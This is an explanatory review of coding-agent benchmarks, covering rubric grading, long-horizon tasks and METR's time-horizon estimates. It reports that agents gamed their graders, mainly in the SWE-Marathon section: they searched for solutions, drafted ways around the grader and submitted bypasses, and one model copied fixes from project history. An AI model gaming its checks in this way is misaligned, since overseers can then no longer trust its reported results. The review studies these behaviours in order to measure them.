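The average score here is 55%, but two of the three patches pass every blocker, so the pass rate is 67%. A FrontierCode score can't be higher than the pass rate. The pass rate is the better measure of how often an agent's work is mergeable, and it doesn't depend on the weights.

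### FrontierCode's results

The headline result at launch was Claude Opus 4.8's score of 13.4% on the hardest 50 of the benchmark's 150 tasks. That was the best score at the time; GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Since each set contains the smaller one, it must have scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50.

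Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (late October 2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects. It also put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that the agent should infer. For example, if the same bug exists in two places and the request mentions only one, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
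| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly. Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7 grew from 7 points to 17. Some of the general drop in scores may come from the scoring rule, because the new version has 43% more blockers. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each blocker independently, it would meet all five blockers 77% of the time and all seven 70% of the time.

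Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has kept the benchmark's tasks private to avoid contamination. The maintainers' involvement makes it less likely that the criteria just reflect Cognition's preferences, but outsiders can't inspect the criteria. Epoch AI takes the figures on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Cognition and notes that different models ran in different harnesses, including Devin. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the benchmark for its own index, which provides an outside check on the scores but not on the criteria.

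Cognition's claim about accuracy is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode accepts wrong patches at an 81% lower rate than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, counting both wrong patches accepted and correct patches rejected.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE and partial credit

The 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE also come from engineers who know the projects and are told to grade as a maintainer would. The scoring is more forgiving because, according to Pigott, a failed blocker caps the score below full marks, for example at 0.60, instead of setting it to zero. With that cap, Patch B would score 0.60. Fourteen of the tasks also have gates, which are conditions the agent must meet to avoid a score of zero, such as leaving the project's own tests alone.

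The control patches for testing the graders included a valid alternative solution for 35 tasks, an adversarial patch for 30, and a lazy or empty patch for 42.

Seven models attempted every task five times in October 2026. The top two were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Attempts with full marks | 26.6% | 23.4% |
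| Tasks with full marks at least once in five | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full marks every time | 9 | 15 |
| Median steps per attempt | 160 | 33 |

The difference between the average scores could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for a paired comparison runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. It also depends on how unfinished attempts are scored. Pigott reports that the testers didn't count attempts that hit the limit on steps or output, and repeated them instead. Opus 5.5 had 27 of these and Astra had none. If they had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5's score would have been about 64%, level with Astra's.

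The average scores also don't measure the share of work that a maintainer would merge. About a quarter of each model's attempts earned full marks, though some of the others may have missed only a minor point.

ExpertCrowd-SWE mainly tests how completely a change works, despite its instructions to authors. Most of its criteria check behaviour through the software's public interface, so that any reasonable design can earn full marks. Language models judge quality on only ten tasks, and their verdicts make up 0.85% of the total weight, so an agent could write clumsy, repetitive code and lose very few marks. FrontierCode is the better guide to code quality, although more of its grading depends on judgement.

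### The case against one reference solution

Gorinova and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks measure the wrong thing. They say that in practice an agent is part of a larger system that divides goals into tasks, supplies background information, runs checks and passes the results to reviewers. A benchmark tests this system in one fixed form, and readers credit the score to the model. They work at Tessl, which has built and released such a system.

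Their main evidence is a set of Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6, which range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. ForgeCode is a poor example because the Terminal-Bench team found that it had copied solutions. But the next-best harness scored 75.3%, which still leaves a range of 17 points.

Gorinova and colleagues' second complaint is that benchmarks grade an agent by how closely it matches one reference solution. They think this is fair only when the instructions leave the agent no real choices, whereas developers often ask agents to choose a design. They cite a study of patches that had passed SWE-bench, in which 29.6% behaved differently from the reference solution but only 7.8% failed further tests written by developers. This suggests that differing from the reference is a poor sign that a patch is wrong. The complaint overstates the problem for SWE-bench, which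 never compares the code itself, though its tests can depend on the original author's choices.

They propose testing for properties that every good solution should have, such as reusing existing code and following the project's conventions. They also want to test parts of the system separately, because a failed task doesn't show whether the model, the background information or a faulty check was responsible. They would still keep the overall score, just as programmers test both single functions and whole programs.

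They acknowledge that the hard part is describing what the system should achieve without dictating how. FrontierCode's rule for long warnings is partly about how the code is written, since both versions print the same thing.

### Whose standards the score reflects

One objection to rubrics is that they replace one author's solution with a few reviewers' tastes. Lu and colleagues call rubric design "inherently subjective", because a maintainer has to choose the criteria, their weights and which are blockers. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that Cognition's review process makes these judgements more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective.

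The objection has some force. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, in many cases because reviewers found something the original had missed. Cognition also reported a security hole to one project. This standard may be better than the one maintainers usually apply, but it no longer simply measures what they would merge.

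Taste matters most in deciding what counts as a blocker. If the maintainer in the jsonschema example had treated the rule about long warnings as a minor criterion, Patch B's score would have been 0.85 instead of 0. The rule is defensible, since the task requires using the function for every warning and a long warning is still one warning. But another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed those lines later.

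Rubric scores are also harder to reproduce. Rerunning a test on the same patch should give the same result, but a language model's grade can vary between runs, and switching to a newer model changes the grader. Pigott reports that ExpertCrowd-SWE limited its use of model grading because of concerns about bias and reliability. FrontierCode can't avoid model grading as easily because ordinary tests don't measure readability.

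Still, leaving taste out would also be misleading. Someone contributing to a project has to satisfy its maintainers, and an agent can learn many of their preferences by reading the code. A criterion seems fair if the agent could have discovered it from the instructions or the repository, and a second maintainer would apply it the same way. The second condition is easy to test, but METR's study didn't test it, because the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches. The audit trail that Ganhotra wants for leaderboards could include how often independent maintainers agree on each blocker. Reporting test results and quality judgements separately would also help, because readers who disagree with the reviewers' tastes could still use the test results.

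Even a good reviewer can only predict how hard a change will be to maintain. To measure this, Gorinova and colleagues suggest comparing a project's complexity, duplicated code and unused code before and after an agent has worked on it. They also suggest tracking how often developers later undo the agent's changes, although this can take weeks to show up and the cause is often unclear. Benchmarks made of separate tasks can't provide this evidence, because each task starts from a fresh copy of the project and the agent never has to build on its own earlier code.

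## Testing work that takes hours or days

An agent that works for hours has to build on its own earlier code, including its mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and any mistake ruins the task, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task and less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-step task. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting harm, and its chance of completing the 500-step task rises to about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

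In general, if a task has *n* steps, the agent errs on a share *ε* of them, and it repairs a share *c* of its errors, then

*P*(success) = (1 − *ε*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

| Steps | No mistakes repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Checking adds 9 points on a 10-step task and 60 points on a 500-step task. So two agents could score similarly on a benchmark of short tasks even if only one could be trusted with a day's work.

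### Why real steps aren't independent

The formula assumes that every unrepaired mistake is fatal and that a mistake has no effect on later steps, but neither is true of real work. In the pylint run, two of the thirteen commands failed and the patch still passed, because a failed search produces an error message and leaves the code unchanged. Mistakes are dangerous when they change the code without producing an error message.

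Mistakes like these also make later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of this effect. In one, Sinha and colleagues used an artificial task and varied the number of errors in the record of a model's earlier answers, without changing the record's format or the point at which they tested the model. The model was more accurate when the record contained fewer errors.

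The other study, ChainSWE, used 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains, each within a single repository. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they started from their own earlier edits. The bugs were the same and each was scored separately, so neither harder bugs nor the number of bugs explains the drop. In almost half of the failures on later bugs (318 of 663), the same system could fix the bug when it started from correct code.

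An unnoticed mistake at step 10 of a 500-step task can affect 490 later steps, compared with only 10 for a mistake at step 490. The formula therefore underestimates the value of early checks on long tasks.

### Is a long task more than many short ones?

An agent may score low on a long task only because it had more chances to fail. Peng and colleagues propose a way to test whether length adds any further difficulty.

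The tester divides the task into stages, each with its own test of completion, such as changing the data model or updating the programming interface. The agent attempts each stage separately from a checkpoint, a saved state in which the earlier stages are already correct. If it passes stage *i* with probability *qᵢ*, its predicted success rate on the whole task is

*P*_expected = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*.

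The same agent, in the same harness, then attempts the whole task from the beginning. Its actual success rate is *P*_observed, and the horizon residual is

Γ = ln(*P*_expected / *P*_observed).

A residual of zero means the long task was as hard as predicted from its parts. A positive residual means the agent did worse than predicted. The residual is negative if the agent did better, which can happen when it learns something in one stage that helps with another.

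In the paper's example, an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four repairs, so it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is about 1.41, meaning it succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted. The residual can also be split between the stages. If the third repair accounts for 0.6 of it, the agent's success rate on that repair fell from 80% at a clean checkpoint to about 44% after its own first two repairs. The tester should examine the third repair first, although the problem may have started earlier.

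Tasks of different difficulty need separate predictions. Suppose an agent's 80% success rate per stage is an average over two equal groups of tasks, with a rate of 100% on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. If each task has four stages, the agent would complete all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. Using the 80% average for every stage would predict only 41%, so the agent would seem to benefit from longer tasks even though it only does the easy ones reliably.

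The method needs a lot of data. By the paper's approximate formula, even 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole task would give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.3, which means the agent could be doing anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times worse than predicted.

The checkpoints can also distort the result. A list of stages gives the agent a way to divide up the work, which it would otherwise have to figure out. This raises the predicted score and can produce a positive residual even if length does no harm. The checkpoints also usually come from a reference solution, and an agent with a different but valid design might never reach them. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable ways of dividing the task and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign for all of them. This is sensible, but it adds to the cost of an already expensive test.

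Peng and colleagues have not tried the method, and none of the earlier studies they reviewed carries out all of it. SWE-Milestone comes close. The agents it tested scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but at most 38% when they worked continuously on one codebase. But nobody has multiplied the separate scores along each chain of dependent milestones, so the ordinary accumulation of errors could explain much of the gap.

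ChainSWE is better evidence that long tasks also measure how well an agent copes with the code it has already written. It is unknown how much this contributes to the low scores on the benchmarks below.

### SWE-Marathon: projects of 40 to 400 hours

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to translate Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, from Go to Rust, with about 3,600 tests to check the result. Another is to build a copy of the chat service Slack. Most tasks come with some visible tests, but a stricter hidden set determines the score. For four of the tasks that copy a product, including the Slack one, a second agent also tries out the interface as a user would, and the score is the lower of the two results.

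The team tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, or 1,300 attempts in total. No combination had a success rate as high as 30%. The median attempt used 7.6 million tokens, but a few enormous attempts raised the mean to 27.2 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens, and most of the rest were repeated history. As on LoLBench, the harness had a large effect on cost. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex.

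Attempts that used more tokens didn't pass more often. When the team ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. In Terminus 2, none of the 71 attempts that compacted their history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. At that rate, about six of the 71 should have passed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But an attempt that is going badly tends to run longer and fill its context, so compaction may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Peng and colleagues point out that only a controlled comparison could settle this.

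A language model also read every trajectory for signs of reward hacking. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent did something suspicious, such as looking for the solution or drafting a way around the grader. In 10.2%, it submitted work that contained a clear bypass. None of these attempts earned credit, but a bypass that got past the grader and left no trace in the trajectory would have counted as a legitimate success.

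GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Datacurve had found the opposite pattern on SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.7 often copied the fix from the project's history and GPT-5.5 never did, so a low rate on one benchmark evidently doesn't reliably predict a low rate on another.

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 526 failures from about half of the tasks. In 42%, the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. The time limits ranged from two to ten hours, and agents weren't told the limits. GPT-5.5 also found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures. This is consistent with errors accumulating over a long task, but it is weak evidence, because once an attempt has failed, one can nearly always think of a test that would have exposed the fault. The team doesn't report how often successful attempts showed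 the same signs.

### Work that depends on earlier work

A long task can have few dependencies. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renames with a migration in which an agent changes a database's structure, then the storage code, then the programming interface, then the client program that uses it. The migration has far fewer steps, but each depends on the one before.

LoopsBench measures this kind of dependence directly. Li and colleagues built its 112 tasks from university programming projects, sequences of merged pull requests, and lines of research in which later papers extended earlier ones. Together, the tasks contain more than 5,300 units of work. One unit depends on another if, for example, it calls a function that the other introduced.

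While the agent works, the benchmark regularly copies the agent's files to a second container and runs the tests there, without showing the agent the results. A unit's tests start to count once all the units it depends on have passed, and they continue to count afterwards. The benchmark can therefore detect when an agent breaks something it had finished, which a test of the final state would record only as a failure.

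The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, solved 17.0% of the tasks in a single run. When an outer program sent it back to unfinished work, it solved 25.0% of the tasks and passed 53.1% of the tests. Some agents had evidently been stopping before they had done all they could.

Claude Code later broke 7.1% of its finished work and mini-SWE-agent only 0.2%, but mini-SWE-agent had finished much less that it could break.

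SlopCodeBench tests whether code becomes harder to extend as an agent adds to it. Agents repeatedly extend their own solutions to 36 problems. In the original study, Peng and colleagues reported that no agent completed any problem. They also reported that the code's structure deteriorated in 77% of trajectories and that it became wordier in 75.5%.

Newer models haven't improved much on it. In Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* table, GPT-6 Astra has a strict solve rate of 16.3%, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5 and 14.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The models were run at different reasoning efforts, and gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

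### Twelve hours on one project

Averages over many tasks don't show what an agent does with its time. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released three Challenges, each a benchmark consisting of one project that the team thinks would take a group of experts months. The agent gets a short description and a large set of tests. There is no limit on time or computing power, though the team's own trials lasted 12 hours.

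One challenge is to make the Rust compiler faster. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 made no significant improvement, and some of its changes made the compiler slower. Another challenge is to write a program that runs the language model Kimi 2.5 quickly, in a single file under 25 kilobytes. The same agent spent its 12 hours trying to match the output of an existing program. It came close but never started working on speed.

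The third is to build a renderer for WebGL, a standard for drawing 3D graphics in web browsers. The renderer must work without a browser or a graphics processor. Devin with Claude Fable 5 passed 96.4% of the tests for WebGL 1.0 but only 20.5% of those for the harder version 2.0. Overall, agents passed about half of the tests needed to solve the challenge.

The team noticed that the agents stopped making progress after some time, yet wouldn't delete large parts of the code and try a different design. If an agent judges its progress by the number of passing tests, it has a reason to avoid a redesign, since a new design begins by failing tests that the old one passed. LoopsBench's rules could reinforce this reluctance, because work that stops passing during a redesign may count as broken even if the agent later restores it.

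The agents also ran the full set of tests when a few would have covered their latest change. A full run can take well over 20 minutes, so an agent that did nothing else for 12 hours would complete fewer than 36. If it instead ran selected tests for one minute after each edit and the full set after every tenth edit, testing ten edits would take about 30 minutes instead of 200. Occasional full runs are still necessary because a change can break code that the selected tests don't cover.

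These observations come from a few early trials, and the team doesn't say how often either behavior occurred. It also didn't test whether telling agents to start over or to run fewer tests would have improved the results. The WebGL scores fit the idea that the agent was stuck with a design suited to version 1.0, but it may instead have run out of time for version 2.0.

### Credit for part of the job

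Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent that passes 96.4% of the tests gets the same score as one that does nothing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, give credit for subtasks instead. Each of their 46 tasks has several subtasks, with a score *rₖ* between 0 and 1 and a weight *wₖ*. The reward for the whole task is

*R* = Σ *wₖrₖ* / Σ *wₖ*.

Suppose the database migration has four subtasks of equal weight: structure, storage, interface and client. Agent A completes all four in three out of ten attempts and none in the other seven. In every attempt, Agent B completes the first three but fails on the client.

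| | Average reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.30 | 30% |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0% |

Agent A is the better choice for unattended work if a reliable test can identify its successful attempts. Agent B may save more time for a developer who can write the client. But Agent B's average reward overstates what it has delivered, because the old client may not work with the new database. A half-finished migration can be worse than none, and the formula doesn't subtract points for damage.

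In the October 2026 version of the study, Grok 4.5 had the best results of 17 models. Its average reward was 0.51, and it solved 28.3% of the tasks if a reward of at least 0.95 counts as success, or 19.6% if only a perfect 1.0 does. Ten models got no perfect scores, but partial credit can still separate them. Kimi K2.6, for example, came close on five tasks despite solving none even at the 0.95 threshold.

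Of the 660 unsuccessful attempts, 518 were still running when the 90-minute limit expired, and these generally weren't close to finishing. The scores therefore depend heavily on speed. An agent that does badly here could still do well on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which allows eight hours.

In another 14 attempts, the agent stopped early with a reward of at least 0.75, apparently treating the task as finished. The team attributes this to weak checking. However, seven models stopped early on the same legal task, with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87, so unclear instructions may be the cause there.

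### ProgramBench: rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and requires the agent to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video program FFmpeg. The agent can run the original any number of times but can't read the contents of the program file or use the internet. It chooses the programming language and the design.

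Another agent made the hidden tests by exploring the original program and recording what it did with various inputs. The median task has 770 tests. They check only behaviour that the agent being tested can discover by running the original, so they can't require an unguessable function name as the pylint task did. They don't measure design, and the models tended to put everything in one large file, unlike the human-written code.

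In May 2026, none of the nine models tested could fully reproduce any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026), updated on 12 October, reports much higher scores for newer models with the same harness, step limit and time limit.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with at least 95% passed | Tasks fully solved | Cost per task |
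|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.0% | 130 | 37 | $68.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 100 | 11 | $11.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.3% | 92 | 6 | $2.87 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7% | 82 | 5 | $17.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.7% | 107 | 14 | $58.52 |

The models rank differently depending on the grading rule. Fable 5.1 has the lowest average score of the five but ranks second on both stricter measures. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by less than 2 points on the average, but it fully solves six times as many tasks and costs about 24 times as much per task.

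Passing every test is very hard when there are this many. If each of 770 tests had an independent 99.9% chance of passing, all of them would pass only 46% of the time. Scoring by the average share of tests passed avoids this problem, but Yang and colleagues warn that the average doesn't reliably correspond to how much of the program works, and that even one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. The 95% threshold is a reasonable compromise for comparing models, but not for deciding whether a new database is safe to use.

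The original programs are open source, so models may remember some of their code. To test this, Yang and colleagues made the models use a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models improved, and the rest barely changed. Memory may have helped some models, but switching languages also adds difficulty. The experiment didn't include the newer models that Vals AI tested.

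Scores on the other long benchmarks are probably out of date too. The newest Claude model in the SWE-Marathon study is Opus 4.8. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 4.8 fully solves 1% of ProgramBench, while Opus 5.5 fully solves 18.5%. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* is dated October but includes neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra. Scores may not have risen as fast on every benchmark, though. On SlopCodeBench, the newer models are hardly ahead of GPT-5.5.

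## Measuring ability by the length of human work

Scores on ProgramBench and LoopsBench can't be compared with each other because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. METR puts tasks on a common scale, the time each would take a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

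The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They started with 170 tasks, all graded automatically. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks that take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. One of these, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are research engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

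The team then paid skilled people to do the tasks and timed them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. When a task has no usable timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

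Next, each agent attempts every task several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, six is now the usual number, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. The last step is to fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

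Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*t*₈₀ = *h* × 2^(−ln 4 / *b*).

With *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 0.7, this comes to about one hour. At a slope of 0.7, each doubling of the task's length roughly halves the odds of success.

| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
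|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

### What the number doesn't mean

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work unattended for that long. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with this horizon might finish a four-hour task in well under an hour, but it might also run all night on a task and fail.

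An agent also can't raise its time horizon by doing many small jobs in a row. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. For the same reason, a hundred independent renames are a poor test of long work.

The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks fall into the first group can rely on the agent for those tasks far more than the average would imply.

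### The estimates, and an interval from 5 to 66 hours

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The first five estimates below come from that release. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder.

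| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

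The top of the interval is about four times the bottom for Opus 4.5 and more than 12 times for Opus 4.6. To find a horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite with human times over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, which left five for locating the limit of its ability. METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, and a random draw of tasks that leaves out most of those five gives a very long horizon.

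The estimate also depends heavily on a few tasks. When METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, it dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

In another test, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The fitted curve assumes that a capable agent almost never fails a very short task, so such failures make it flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Readers therefore need both horizons, because an agent can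 become more reliable while its 50% horizon falls.

By May, when METR added Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long.

### The suite of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the first results from METR's newer suite on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The old suite stopped being reliable well below a working week, so METR needed to add much longer tasks. Most of the human times for the added tasks are estimates, however, so the working-week figure depends heavily on how good those estimates are.

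The update also includes work that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful. They rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few tasks of this kind to support a trend.

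### Has growth quickened?

| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as reported | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Kwa and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that growth had sped up in 2024. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

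The choice of tasks affects the rate, which is one reason for doubt. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the new one. The two calculations use mostly the same models, so most of the difference comes from the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The interval for the newer figure, 107 to 161 days, doesn't quite include the older one.

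Each doubling may also represent a different amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

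This finding strengthens the case that progress has sped up. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took place in the easy range, and the horizon doubled about every six months. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released a year later, all of the growth was above that range, and the horizon doubled about every three months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would still be just under five months. Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a trend, but the growth seems too large for measurement error to explain.

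Like time horizons, an index that combines many benchmarks points to faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes METR's finding, based on this index, that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

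### Estimated times for the longest tasks

METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated how long the others would take. By its analysis, 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and even for single timed attempts, 80% are within a factor of three.

If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Some of the longest tasks probably have overestimated times, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models in particular. When METR treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by 10–15%. A statistical correction for the noise suggested a reduction of about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. The model's horizon is therefore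 probably shorter than the headline figure, but no correction METR tried lowers it to the level of early 2025.

There is also an error in the other direction, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who failed would presumably have needed more time. On the longer tasks of the original suite, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for failures lengthens horizons by 28–47%. In that reanalysis, uncertainty about the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but it never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested, the human times for long tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

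### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and come with an automatic grader, unlike most jobs in a software company. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. The method also showed exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, with a shorter doubling time. These results support the exponential trend more than they support any particular estimate of the time horizon.

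A task's measured length also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers who knew the code. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, though a maintainer might need only 20 minutes.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between the chart and real work is enormous. Naam compared horizons at 80% success, taken from data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work, with estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

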